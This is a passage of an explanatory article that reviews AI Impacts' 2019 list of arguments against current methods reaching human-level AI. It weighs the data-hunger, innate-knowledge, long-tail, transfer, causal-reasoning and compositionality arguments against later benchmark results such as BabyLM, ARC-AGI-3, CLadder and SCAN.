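# AI Impacts' List of Arguments That Current Methods Will Not Reach Human-Level AI

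## What the page lists and how it was compiled

AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* lists published arguments that the AI techniques known in 2019 will not lead to machines as capable as people. It appeared on 12 August 2019 and was last updated on 7 October 2019. Robert Long and Asya Bergal contributed the research and writing. The page is short, with one sentence for each argument and a reference to the people who made it, among them cognitive scientists, philosophers and a roboticist. Readers can now compare each argument with several years of results from newer systems.

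AI Impacts is a project that studies the likely consequences of human-level AI and writes for researchers, funders and policymakers. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Katja Grace founded it in 2014, according to the *AI Impacts* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Grace is its lead researcher, and it is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Much of its output is reference pages on single questions, including the 2019 list. The list gives no date or probability for human-level AI.

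### "Current methods" and "human-level AI"

Long and Bergal use "current methods" to mean known ways of engineering AI that involve no "qualitatively new ideas", a phrase they take from Christiano. In a 2017 essay, *Prosaic AI Alignment*, he suggested that engineers might be able to build "prosaic" AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the full range of human abilities) without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. The list collects reasons to doubt this idea, which AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* explains as the claim that existing techniques would suffice if scaled up far enough.

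Most of the page's sources criticize two techniques, deep learning and reinforcement learning. Deep learning trains a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple connected units, by showing it examples and adjusting the connections to reduce its errors. Reinforcement learning replaces the labelled examples with trial and reward. The system acts, receives a score, and shifts towards actions that scored well. A large language model (LLM) combines the two techniques. The blog post *An AI Miracle Malcontent* describes how a large, deep network learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, and how a smaller amount of reinforcement learning then enables it to hold a conversation. LLMs can also learn a new task from the prompt alone, with no change to the network's connections, which is called in-context learning.

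Long and Bergal say they have no precise definition of "current" techniques. Training the same kind of network on a thousand times more text surely needs no new idea, but larger changes are harder to classify. They were interviewing AI safety researchers in the same weeks, and one of them, Rohin Shah, also found the term "obnoxiously hard to define". In *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, Shah recalls giving a 30 to 40% chance that AGI would use "essentially current techniques". Another interviewee, Adam Gleave, gave 10 to 20% to the narrower possibility that AGI would come from small variations on current techniques, with vastly more data and computing power. Both men were fairly optimistic about AI safety, but both thought human-level AI would more likely than not use something new, so neither would have found the list's conclusion strange.

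"Human-level AI" has a firmer but very demanding definition. The page first describes it loosely, as performance comparable to that of humans, and then uses a test from a 2016 survey of AI researchers: "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This includes physical tasks, so a system that could prove theorems beyond any living mathematician would still fall short if no robot could unblock a drain. A machine that translated contracts better than any lawyer, but at three times the lawyer's fee, would also fall short.

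This makes the sceptic's case easier, because the sceptic needs to find only one kind of work that current methods can never do well and cheaply. A sceptic could also be right under this definition but wrong about most of what people care about, since machines could take over a large share of the world's work long before they can do all of it. The wording also affects experts' forecasts. In a talk the following year, *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*, Bergal noted that AI researchers gave more than a 5% chance of human-level machine intelligence within 20 years, yet fairly low odds of all jobs being automated within 50. She concluded that such surveys deserve little weight.

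### What got in and what stayed out

Long and Bergal started from well-known criticisms they had already come across, searched for more, and asked colleagues familiar with AI for suggestions. They set a low bar for inclusion, accepting any argument that sounded plausible to them or that they believed other researchers took seriously. They did not rank the arguments or take a position on which were strong.

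A work can be on the list even if its author never said that current methods would fail. Brenden Lake and colleagues, for instance, appear twice for a 2016 paper, *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. According to Shah's summary in *Building AIs that learn and think like people*, the paper's core claim is that researchers should aim for systems that work as flexibly as humans do, which is a fairly hopeful research programme. By contrast, Rodney Brooks, the roboticist on the list, is a pessimist and wrote in 2018 that he expected human-level AI to take "hundreds of years".

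The list leaves out arguments about what goes on inside a machine, though the page mentions two classic examples. John Searle argued in 1980 that a person could produce sensible replies in Chinese by following rules for shuffling symbols, without understanding the language. In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up stored answers, and denied that it was intelligent. Both arguments are compatible with the machine behaving perfectly well. AI Impacts is concerned with behaviour, and agrees with the philosopher David Chalmers that systems with human-level outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious or "truly" intelligent.

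Long and Bergal also left out most of what philosophers call undercutting defeaters. For example, the claim that recent progress was exaggerated undermines one reason to expect deep learning to reach human level, but it gives no reason to think deep learning will fail. AI Impacts wanted arguments that do give such a reason. The page also doesn't present the case for current methods, so counting its entries can't show how likely those methods are to reach human level.

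### The twelve arguments

The page sorts its arguments by where the evidence comes from. Inside-view arguments are based on something said to be wrong with or missing from the way current methods work, while outside-view arguments are based only on how similar efforts have turned out. A large subgroup of the inside-view arguments, labeled "capacities", covers abilities that human-level AI would need and that current methods allegedly cannot, or can hardly, provide.

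More of the material comes from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus than from anyone else, mostly from *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), the most-cited work on the page. The page also cites his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) and a 2015 article on common sense that he wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. The oldest source is a 1988 critique of neural networks by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Lake and Marco Baroni's *Generalization Without Systematicity* (2017) tests a related worry by experiment. Another source is a 2018 paper on the limits of machine learning by Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect. The argument about rare situations comes from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019). For the outside view, Long and Bergal cite Brooks's essay series *Steps Toward Super Intelligence*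 (2018), a 2018 essay by the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan, and Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010).

| Kind | Argument | What it claims | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside view | Innate knowledge | Intelligence depends on prior knowledge that nobody can at present feasibly instil by learning, artificial evolution or hand-coding | Marcus (2018) |
| Inside view | Data hunger | Reaching human level with current methods would take more data than people can collect or generate | Marcus (2018) |
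| Inside view | Long tails | The world contains a vast number of unlikely situations that training may miss, and a system will probably do much worse on them | Mitchell (2019) |
| Capacity | Causal models | Human-level AI needs rich, flexible models of what causes what, good enough to explain events | Lake and colleagues (2016); Marcus (2018); Pearl (2018) |
| Capacity | Compositionality | It must combine known words and concepts systematically into new meanings | Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988); Marcus (2001); Lake and Baroni (2017) |
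| Capacity | Symbolic rules | It must learn abstract rules, where current methods extract statistical patterns | Marcus (2018) |
| Capacity | Hierarchical structure | It must handle parts nested within larger parts, like clauses in a sentence | Marcus (2018) |
| Capacity | Transfer learning | It must carry lessons from one task over to tasks that are similar or that differ in systematic ways | Marcus (2018); Lake and colleagues (2016) |
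| Capacity | Common sense | It must use everyday knowledge to understand language and reason about new situations | Brooks (2018); Marcus and Davis (2015) |
| Outside view | Lack of progress | Tasks that researchers set decades ago, such as skilful use of a robot arm and open-ended question-answering, remain unsolved | Brooks (2018); Jordan (2018) |
| Outside view | Past predictions | Earlier researchers wrongly expected the methods of their own day to reach human-level AI | Chalmers (2010) |
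| Outside view | Other fields | Several fields took centuries or more to crack, and AI could be another | Brooks (2018) |

The copy on AI Impacts' main site has only eleven of these. The copy on its wiki adds an entry on long tails, and names Mitchell without giving a full reference. The page also dates Brooks inconsistently, as 2019 under common sense and 2018 under lack of progress, though AI Impacts' notes show that both entries are based on the same post.

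Long and Bergal warn that the twelve arguments on their list may overlap, and that some may be special cases of others. For example, a system that cannot form abstract rules will probably struggle to transfer what it learns to a task that differs in some systematic way. The sources overlap too. Marcus's 2018 paper supports six of the arguments and is the only source for four, and the entries on innate knowledge and data hunger cite the same section of it. Related arguments may well succeed or fail together, so counting all twelve as independent overstates the case against deep learning.

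### How a capacity argument works

The six capacity arguments share a form:

1. Human-level AI requires a certain ability.
2. Current methods cannot supply that ability.
3. So current methods will not lead to human-level AI.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but according to a footnote on the page, one can deny either. Denying the first means saying that machines can do the work without the ability. For example, people may need common sense to drive a car through a strange town, but a machine could conceivably manage with enough recorded driving. Denying the second means accepting that the ability is necessary but saying that current methods can produce it. A machine that does the job without the ability is evidence against the first premise, while one that turns out to have the ability is evidence against the second. In practice it can be hard to tell which has happened,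 because a good answer looks the same from the outside.

The second premise also has a stronger and a weaker reading, because the page describes capacities that are "difficult or impossible" to engineer. If they are impossible, current methods will never reach human level, but if they are only difficult, it follows only that reaching it will be slow or expensive, a much weaker claim that many enthusiasts would accept.

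The page predates GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The claims in its sources about what current methods cannot do are mostly based on image classifiers, game-playing programs and recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time while carrying a running memory. *Deep learning - deeper flaws?*, a 2018 blog review of such critiques, gives typical examples of the evidence. Its author trained networks to recognise handwritten digits that were either rotated or had their colours inverted, but the networks failed on digits that were both. The review also cites a game-playing system that needed about 83 hours of play to reach human level on an Atari game that a person picks up in a minute or two.

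Language systems were already improving when the list appeared. Six days earlier, MIRI's *August 2019 Newsletter* (2019) reported scores of 89.0 and 90.4 on Winograd schemas, a test researchers had designed to require common sense by making a program work out what a pronoun refers to. But later that month, Axios (2019) described fears about deep learning among some of the field's leading figures.

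A capacity argument can be right even if human-level AI arrives soon. The ability may be necessary and the methods of 2019 may be unable to supply it, but someone could then invent a method that can. Distinguishing this outcome from a refutation requires deciding whether a later system counts as "current" in the 2019 sense, which is difficult because the definition is vague. Today's language models seem easy to classify, since they all run on deep learning, as Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* points out, and reinforcement learning is older still. A language model that writes a program, runs it and reads the result is harder to classify. Neural networks and program interpreters both existed in 2019, but a critic who had asked for symbolic rules could fairly reply that the interpreter supplies them.

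### What Long and Bergal said later

Bergal returned to the subject in her 2020 talk, soon after GPT-3's release. She discussed several of the list's arguments, including those about innate knowledge, causal models, hierarchical structure and the supply of data. In her "non-expert opinion", there was not enough evidence to call current methods fundamentally insufficient in any of these ways. She did not think the evidence pointed strongly the other way either, and expected the next five years of research to help clarify the question.

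Bergal also drew a distinction that the list lacks. Current methods might be capable of reaching human level in principle but never get there because the work is too hard to fund. On this view, investors put money into AI as long as it earns money, neural networks automate the few jobs that suit them, and then the funding stops. The usual example was self-driving cars, which were years behind schedule. Bergal thought the strength of this worry depends on whether AI must take over human jobs one at a time, or whether a fairly general system comes first and then takes over many jobs at once. When asked what would persuade her that human-level AI was ten years off, she was unsure, but suggested evidence that the supposed theoretical problems were not real. Her examples included causal models and hierarchical structure.

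Long went back to the first item on the list in *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence* (2024). He asks whether built-in, subject-specific knowledge is the only possible road to human-level AI, and whether it is the most practical one. His answer to the first question is clearly no. The usual arguments copy a claim about children, who seem to hear too little language to learn it without some inborn help, but AI systems often get far more data than any child. On the second question he sees a trade-off, since a system does not have to learn what engineers put in directly. But he thinks the evidence of the past decade favours learning, because systems that start with little built-in knowledge and train on a lot of data have kept beating those with expert knowledge written in.

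## Learning from little data: innate knowledge, data hunger, rare situations and transfer

Long's case for learning depends on a large supply of examples. Four of the twelve arguments on AI Impacts' list concern what happens when examples are scarce: data hunger, innate knowledge, long tails and transfer.

### Data hunger

In *Deep Learning*, Marcus uses an invented word to show how few examples people need to learn a concept. He defines a "schmister" as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who reads the definition can immediately tell whether they or their best friend has one, and can infer that their parents probably no longer do. Marcus writes that deep learning "lacks a mechanism for learning abstractions through explicit, verbal definition", and works best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples.

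Marcus was right about the image classifiers and game-playing programs of the time, but language models can learn a new word from a definition in the prompt, which is a form of in-context learning. OpenAI's researchers ran nearly this test on GPT-3 in 2020. They gave it definitions of invented words and asked it to use each one in a sentence, and the sentences mostly made sense. Anyone can now type Marcus's definition into a chatbot and ask it questions about a family tree.

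Models need a lot of text to acquire this ability, though. The yearly BabyLM Challenge limits entrants to roughly the amount of language a child encounters (100 million words in the main track and 10 million in a smaller one). *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers looked into testing the models with prompts alone, but gave up because models trained on so little text could not reliably learn in context. The paper cites an earlier finding that the parts of a network responsible for in-context learning develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At the usual 1.3 tokens per word, that is about 2 to 4 billion words. A five-year-old has heard about 50 million, so a model needs some 40 to 80 times as much language before it can learn what a schmister is from a definition.

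Developers far exceed this minimum. Children hear 100,000 to 1 million words a month, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), while even open-source models routinely train on trillions. The table below compares one trillion words, the low end for these models, with three estimates of how many words a person has heard. The figure for age 13 comes from *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), and the one for college age from *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026).

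| Age | Words heard | How many times more a trillion-word model has read |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 to 40 million at most | at least 25,000 |
| 13 | about 100 million | about 10,000 |
| College age | about 350 million | about 2,900 |

The papers behind the last two rows both warn against reading too much into such comparisons. Children hear language from people, about things they can see and touch, while a model gets only the text. Still, a ratio in the thousands would remain large after many adjustments for such differences. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* finds that children use what they hear more and more efficiently as they learn, while language models improve at a constant proportional rate, even when they train on speech addressed to children.

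Some of the text that language models train on may be unnecessary, at least for learning grammar. The standard test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a model scores a point when it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares several projects' results on this test. The best model, GPT-BERT, scored 0.81 after training on 10 million words and 0.86 after 100 million, against roughly 0.9 for an individual person. *Reading Without a Reader* reports 0.805 for a conventional small model trained on about 230 billion words. A better training recipe therefore achieved about the same score with 23,000 times less text, although GPT-BERT went over its text several times and the two papers may not have run the test identically.

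In the 2025 round, however, Charpentier and colleagues also tested the models' knowledge of everyday facts, and the scores stayed close to 0.5, the level expected from guessing. No entry in the 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, on the overall average. The organisers have since widened the competition without loosening the limits. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track covering English, Dutch and Chinese.

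But needing a lot of data counts against current methods only if the supply also runs out, as AI Impacts' entry requires. Developers have collected enough written language to produce models that can learn what a schmister is. Collecting data is harder for work that leaves little text behind, such as handling objects with a robot arm.

Developers can also generate data. Marcus's own examples of data hunger include DeepMind's board-game programs, which played against themselves, and a program can do that for as long as someone pays to run it. Reinforcement learning gives language models similar practice on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as writing a mathematical proof or software that has to pass tests. The supply of practice in mathematics and programming therefore has no obvious limit, but writing such as a eulogy is harder to grade automatically.

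Without an automatic check, another model usually has to write or grade the material, and small-scale results are mixed. In the winning entry to a 2025 BabyLM track for this approach, a small model continued a story, a larger one graded the result for coherence, readability and creativity, and the small model was trained by reinforcement learning to earn higher grades. It averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, while the best model trained on ordinary text scored 63.0. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction is not yet as effective as plain training on natural language. In *Baby Scale* (2026), however, models trained on machine-written text improved faster in word meaning and world knowledge than models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard between 6 and 36 months.

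A teacher model has been trained on far more text than any child encounters, so using it to train another model doesn't reduce the total amount of data involved. That matters for imitating how a child learns, but much less for building human-level AI. Current methods need as much data as Marcus thought, but the claim that they won't get enough looks weak for anything people write down or computers can check.

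### Innate knowledge

According to AI Impacts' entry on innate knowledge, learning, artificial evolution and hand-coding are all unfeasible at present as ways of giving a machine prior knowledge. The entry cites section 3.1 of Marcus's paper, but that section is about learning a made-up word, "schmister". Marcus discusses prior knowledge in sections 3.6 and 5.3, where he takes a milder position.

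In those sections Marcus mostly complained that researchers don't try to build in prior knowledge. One group trained a network to predict how towers of blocks fall, and had it learn the physics from raw pixels instead of giving it Newton's laws. Marcus saw "a very strong bias against including prior knowledge" in the field. The main exception he allowed was convolution, a way of wiring an image network so that it treats an object the same wherever it appears in the picture. He also proposed borrowing innate machinery from infants. His candidates included a way to represent variables and a distinction between kinds of thing and individual things, and he also pointed to the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's work on how babies represent space, time and objects.

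This is a research proposal, which would make little sense if Marcus thought building in knowledge was hopeless. He does say it is technically hard, because a network stores correlations between features and so has no obvious place for a statement like "all men are mortal". That reason applies to writing knowledge in by hand. Neither section mentions artificial evolution. The case against learning is the one that language models give most reason to doubt.

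Human writing is full of the knowledge Marcus wanted, such as the facts that dropped things fall, people die and sisters have ages. A network that gets good at predicting such text learns much of this without an engineer coding it in, and carries what it learns into every later task. On this view, the initial training plays the role that evolution played for people.

One objection is that infants can learn from little data before they can read. In experiments that Marcus and his colleagues published in 1999, seven-month-olds picked up abstract, language-like rules from a small number of unlabelled examples in two minutes, and later work suggested that newborns can do something similar. The claim about children's language that Long discussed, which linguists call the "poverty of the stimulus", also supports this objection. Noam Chomsky argued that the sentences a child hears fit infinitely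 many grammars, so children must be born with constraints on what a grammar can be.

Some researchers think language models have refuted Chomsky, since they learn grammar without built-in grammatical constraints. Bazin and colleagues disagree, because the models that do well have read far more than a person could. Models trained on about as much language as a child receives do worst on the constructions that matter to Chomsky's side. A network trained on 10 million words scored 0.65 on a test of these constructions and hardly beat chance at forming questions. Raising the total to 50 million words did not improve its ability to form questions. It also seemed to matter little whether the text was speech to children or Wikipedia, which suggests that networks and children learn in different ways. Bazin and colleagues add that these results don't prove that an inborn grammar is necessary.

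The infant evidence shows that people become capable quickly with very little input, and models trained on a child's amount of data still can't match them. But, as Long pointed out, AI systems aren't limited to that amount. The objection still holds only for knowledge that babies have and that can't be learned from text.

### Long tails

AI Impacts credits the argument about rare situations only to "Mitchell (2019)". The most likely source is Melanie Mitchell's book of that year, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, which explains the problem using self-driving cars. Nearly every situation a car encounters is routine, but there are a vast number of possible unusual situations, each so unlikely that the training data may not include it.

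Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare event on the road, such as a mattress sliding off a lorry or a horse in the fast lane, and each kind occurs once every 100 million miles. A rare event of some kind then occurs every 10,000 miles, which for many drivers is about once a year. A car trained on 10 million miles of driving will meet about 1,000 rare events, but the expected number of any given kind is only 0.1, so the chance of never meeting that kind is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. The car will therefore have missed roughly 9,000 kinds, and will encounter one of them about every 11,000 miles. Reducing the missed share to 1% would take about 460 million miles of training. Engineers can also stage rare events in a simulator, but only the ones they think of.

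By the same calculation, a person sees far fewer of these events. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 600,000 miles and meets about 60 rare events, so they miss more than 99% of the kinds of rare event. Yet most people who find a horse in the fast lane slow down, even though they have never practised for it, because they know what horses are.

Gaps in the training data are therefore not enough to show that current methods will fail. The argument also requires that a system will probably do much worse in situations its training data lacked, and driverless fleets can test this. In the example, a fleet that covers another 10 million miles after training will meet about 900 events of unfamiliar kinds. If its crash rate is low over that distance, it must be coping with most of them, though a low rate over only 50,000 miles would be very weak evidence.

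In 2017 there was good evidence that language systems did much worse. Marcus describes an experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang on neural networks that answered questions about a passage by highlighting words in it. One network correctly picked out John Elway when asked about a Super Bowl quarterback. Jia and Liang then added an irrelevant sentence to the passage, about a fictional quarterback called Jeff Dean in a fictional "Champ Bowl". Across sixteen models, additions like this cut mean accuracy from 75% to 36%.

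Jia and Liang wrote their sentences to mislead the networks, so the drop in performance doesn't show how often ordinary text would have the same effect. It suggests that the networks were matching surface patterns, since the extra sentence resembles an answer only in its wording. Marcus saw this as one case of a general weakness, in which networks do well on inputs close to their training examples and fail on inputs further away. He had found the same weakness in his 1990s experiments with even and odd numbers.

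### Transfer

Marcus's best-known example of failed transfer is Breakout, an Atari game where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A popular video credited a DeepMind system with realising that the best tactic is to dig a tunnel through the bricks. Researchers at the company Vicarious then trained a more efficient successor and tested it on slightly altered versions of the game, with the paddle at a different height or a wall in the middle of the screen, and it failed. Marcus concluded that such systems had learned what to do in a narrow set of familiar positions, but not what a wall or a tunnel is.

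He also suggested a better test, in which a system plays many games and applies what it learns from one to another. For example, practice at one first-person shooter should improve its play at another with entirely different images and equipment. Learning each game separately, as DeepMind's Atari system did, would not count.

The closest thing to this with recent results is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games released in March 2026. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) says in *ARC-AGI-3* that the games avoid language and outside knowledge and rely only on "Core Knowledge priors". That term comes from Spelke's work, so the games draw on much the same innate knowledge that Marcus wanted to borrow from infants.

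People can solve all of the games. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, so a player who succeeds through extensive trial and error scores badly. The foundation originally used the second-best person's count, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a single lucky early choice could affect that baseline too much.

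At first the leading models could barely play. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The analysts reviewed 160 replays and found that models dropped correct hypotheses or stuck to wrong ones. In one common failure, a model recognized the local effect of an action but misunderstood the game as a whole, which is similar to Marcus's complaint about Breakout.

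Some of the trouble came from the software around the models. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. ARC Prize now tests models in two ways. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With a "provider adapter", which uses tools from the model's developer, it also keeps its hidden reasoning. The table combines the standard scores, most of them from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), with the highest scores on ARC Prize's own pages, including *Results*.

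| Model | Standard set-up | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

A 30-point drop from a change of set-up resembles the brittleness Jia and Liang found, except that the irrelevant sentences in their tests shouldn't affect a competent reader. Anyone would play worse if they forgot their train of thought after every move, so the adapter scores seem the fairer comparison with people, though the foundation believes a future AGI should manage with the standard set-up too.

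The results are hard to reconcile with the claim that current methods can't transfer what they learn. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to continue to need fewer actions. In a separate run that let Astra write code, it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. Whereas the Breakout agent couldn't cope with one extra wall, Astra began with a program for finding its way around, then added rules for combat and a model of the patrols.

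Astra's success also bears on innate knowledge, because the games require a basic grasp of objects and space, which Astra presumably learned in training. Astra used few moves, but that count leaves out its training. A person starts the first level having heard a few hundred million words, while the model has probably read trillions.

Not every system built by current methods has this skill. ARC Prize lists a small November model from Thinking Machines at 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the original set of still puzzles, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The skill is also expensive. Astra's 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, so the same money would have bought about 1,470 human attempts. AI Impacts' definition requires machines to be cheaper as well as better than people, so they don't yet meet it on this task.

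The foundation does not call Astra an AGI, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Faisal reports that the foundation's next test, due in early 2027, will be about inventing new ideas. Marcus's own test is also unresolved, because ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly a model learns an unfamiliar game, but not whether finishing one game makes it better at the next.

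## Causal models, compositionality, symbolic rules and hierarchical structure

GPT-6 Astra did well at the maze game in ARC-AGI-3 partly because it worked out how the patrols moved. Four of the list's arguments concern this sort of structured knowledge.

### Causal models

In Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, questions about cause and effect fall into three levels:

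- **Association**, P(y | x): how likely is y, given that we saw x? Do patients who took the drug recover more often?
- **Intervention**, P(y | do(x)): how likely is y if we make x happen? Would more patients recover if doctors gave everyone the drug?
- **Counterfactuals**, P(y_x | x', y'): how likely would y have been under x, given that x' and y' actually happened? Would this patient, who took the drug and recovered, have recovered without it?

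Pearl claimed that no amount of information from one level is enough to answer questions at a higher level. He placed machine learning on the bottom level because in 2018 it consisted almost entirely of fitting observed data.

Suppose half of all patients have a severe form of a disease, and doctors mostly treat the severe cases.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery in mild cases | 90% | 80% |
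| Recovery in severe cases | 40% | 30% |
| Share of the group with severe disease | 80% | 20% |
| Raw recovery rate | 50% | 70% |
| Recovery rate adjusted for severity | 65% | 55% |

The raw rates make the treatment look harmful, but only because the treated patients were sicker to begin with. Pearl computes the effect of an intervention with the formula P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z), where z is severity. The formula weights mild and severe cases by their share of all patients, half each here. The recovery rate is then 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65% with treatment and 55% without it, so the treatment helps.

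This adjustment is correct only if severity came before treatment. If the drug itself had made patients severely ill, the same table would mean it cuts recovery from 70% to 50%. The table doesn't show which of these happened, so an analyst has to learn that from another source.

Experiments have a similar limit, because different causal explanations can predict the same results. Suppose that in a randomised trial on severely ill patients, 40% recover with the drug and 30% without. The drug might help 10% of patients while another 30% recover either way, in which case a treated patient who recovered had a 75% chance of recovering anyway. Or it might help 40% of patients and harm the 30% who would have recovered without it, in which case that chance was zero.

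The mathematics is sound, but it applies to people as much as to machines, and it restricts only learners that get nothing but observations. Language models get text, which includes reports of experiments and explanations of their results. Pearl accepted this in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, an interview with Mackenzie (2023), where he said the restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text". After some prompting, ChatGPT had correctly told him whether a prisoner would have survived a firing squad if one of the two riflemen hadn't fired. Pearl still thought it had no causal model of its own and wouldn't apply the same reasoning to another problem with the same structure. He put reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths", because a system that tries out moves learns from interventions. In his view, though, it can't work out the effect of a move it hasn't tried.

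In a later podcast, Peterman's *Turing Award Winner*, Pearl proposed a harder test. The system would get raw data about patients, smoking and cancer, along with some experiments it could run, but not the articles in which doctors have already interpreted such data. He didn't think a language model could pass.

Written tests of causal reasoning have been hard to interpret. The CLadder test uses templates to generate yes/no questions at all three of Pearl's levels. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's models and several open-weight ones on it. The OpenAI models got 92 to 95% right with reasoning switched on, but a simple statistical classifier got 87% from surface features, such as which of two percentages in the question was larger. Deleting the description of the causal links, which a proper solution needs, barely lowered the language models'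 scores. Clarke and colleagues think the models probably learned the templates' quirks from copies of the test online.

The same models did no better than chance on CounterBench, a test with questions about chains of made-up events (X causes V1, V1 causes V2, and so on, so would Y occur without X?). With reasoning on, GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 52.1%. These low scores probably reflect the prompt more than the models, because Clarke and colleagues asked the language models for one-word answers. In the paper that introduced the test, *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), several models scored exactly 50% on most question types by giving the same answer every time. GPT-4o went from 52.8% to 75.8% when the prompt included steps for following the causal links, and the paper's own step-by-step method reached 89.9%. It would be odd if a 2024 model could follow these chains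 and GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't. CounterBench also has shortcuts of its own, since the simple classifier scored 79%.

Tests in which the model has to investigate something are closer to what Pearl asked for. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent studies imaginary crystals governed by hidden equations and then predicts the frequency of a new crystal. Given only past measurements of six variables, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but its map of the causes was poor, with an F1 score of 0.471, where 1 means finding every causal link and adding no false ones. When it could also change the crystals' properties, its accuracy fell to 80% but its F1 score rose to 0.80. Pearl's theory predicts roughly this for any learner, since observation can be enough for prediction but often can't determine what causes what.

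In *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), agents choose their own experiments on a fixed budget. The variables have random names, so agents can't rely on what they remember about topics such as smoking. Across thirteen models, 94.5% of the mistakes came from poor experimental design rather than from misreading the evidence. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the results of well-controlled experiments, it found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases. In 15 other trials, it was shown the causal map and only had to measure the effects, but it never ran a controlled experiment.

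The pooled figure averages over large differences between models. GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to, and found exactly the right causes every time in the trials where Liu and colleagues compared it with coached models. The world it investigated was simple, with linear equations and no hidden causes, and a textbook statistical procedure solved it in 299 of 300 attempts. Astra also learned its statistics from books, as human scientists do. Even so, it came close to passing Pearl's test, which makes it hard to maintain that current methods can't discover causes, though it is less clear whether they can do so in a messy setting like a hospital.

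### Compositionality

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", because both thoughts are built from the same parts by the same rules. They concluded that a neural network that only learns associations is a poor model of the mind, because it could understand one sentence without being able to understand the other.

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested this with an experiment called SCAN. A network learns to translate commands into actions, so that "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. It then has to translate commands it hasn't seen. The results depended heavily on how the new commands differed from the training commands.

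| New commands | Best network's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands needing longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", a command practised only on its own | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", a command practised only on its own | 1.2% |

The networks had been trained on "run twice" and "walk twice", and had learned "jump", but they couldn't carry out "jump twice". They managed "turn left" because the same action is also part of commands such as "walk left", which gave them plenty of examples of how to use it. After training on 32 different combinations with "jump", the best network got 88.4% of the rest right, but a person who knows what "twice" means doesn't need that many examples.

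Five years later, a language model solved SCAN without any extra training. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou, Schärli and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 examples of how to break a long command into shorter ones and translate them in order. Its accuracy on the longer sequences was 99.7%, against 16.2% when the prompt showed worked translations but not how to break up the command. However, the researchers had chosen their examples to cover the meaning of every SCAN command, so they gave the model most of the rules. The model could apply those rules to longer commands than those in the prompt, which the 2017 networks mostly couldn't do.

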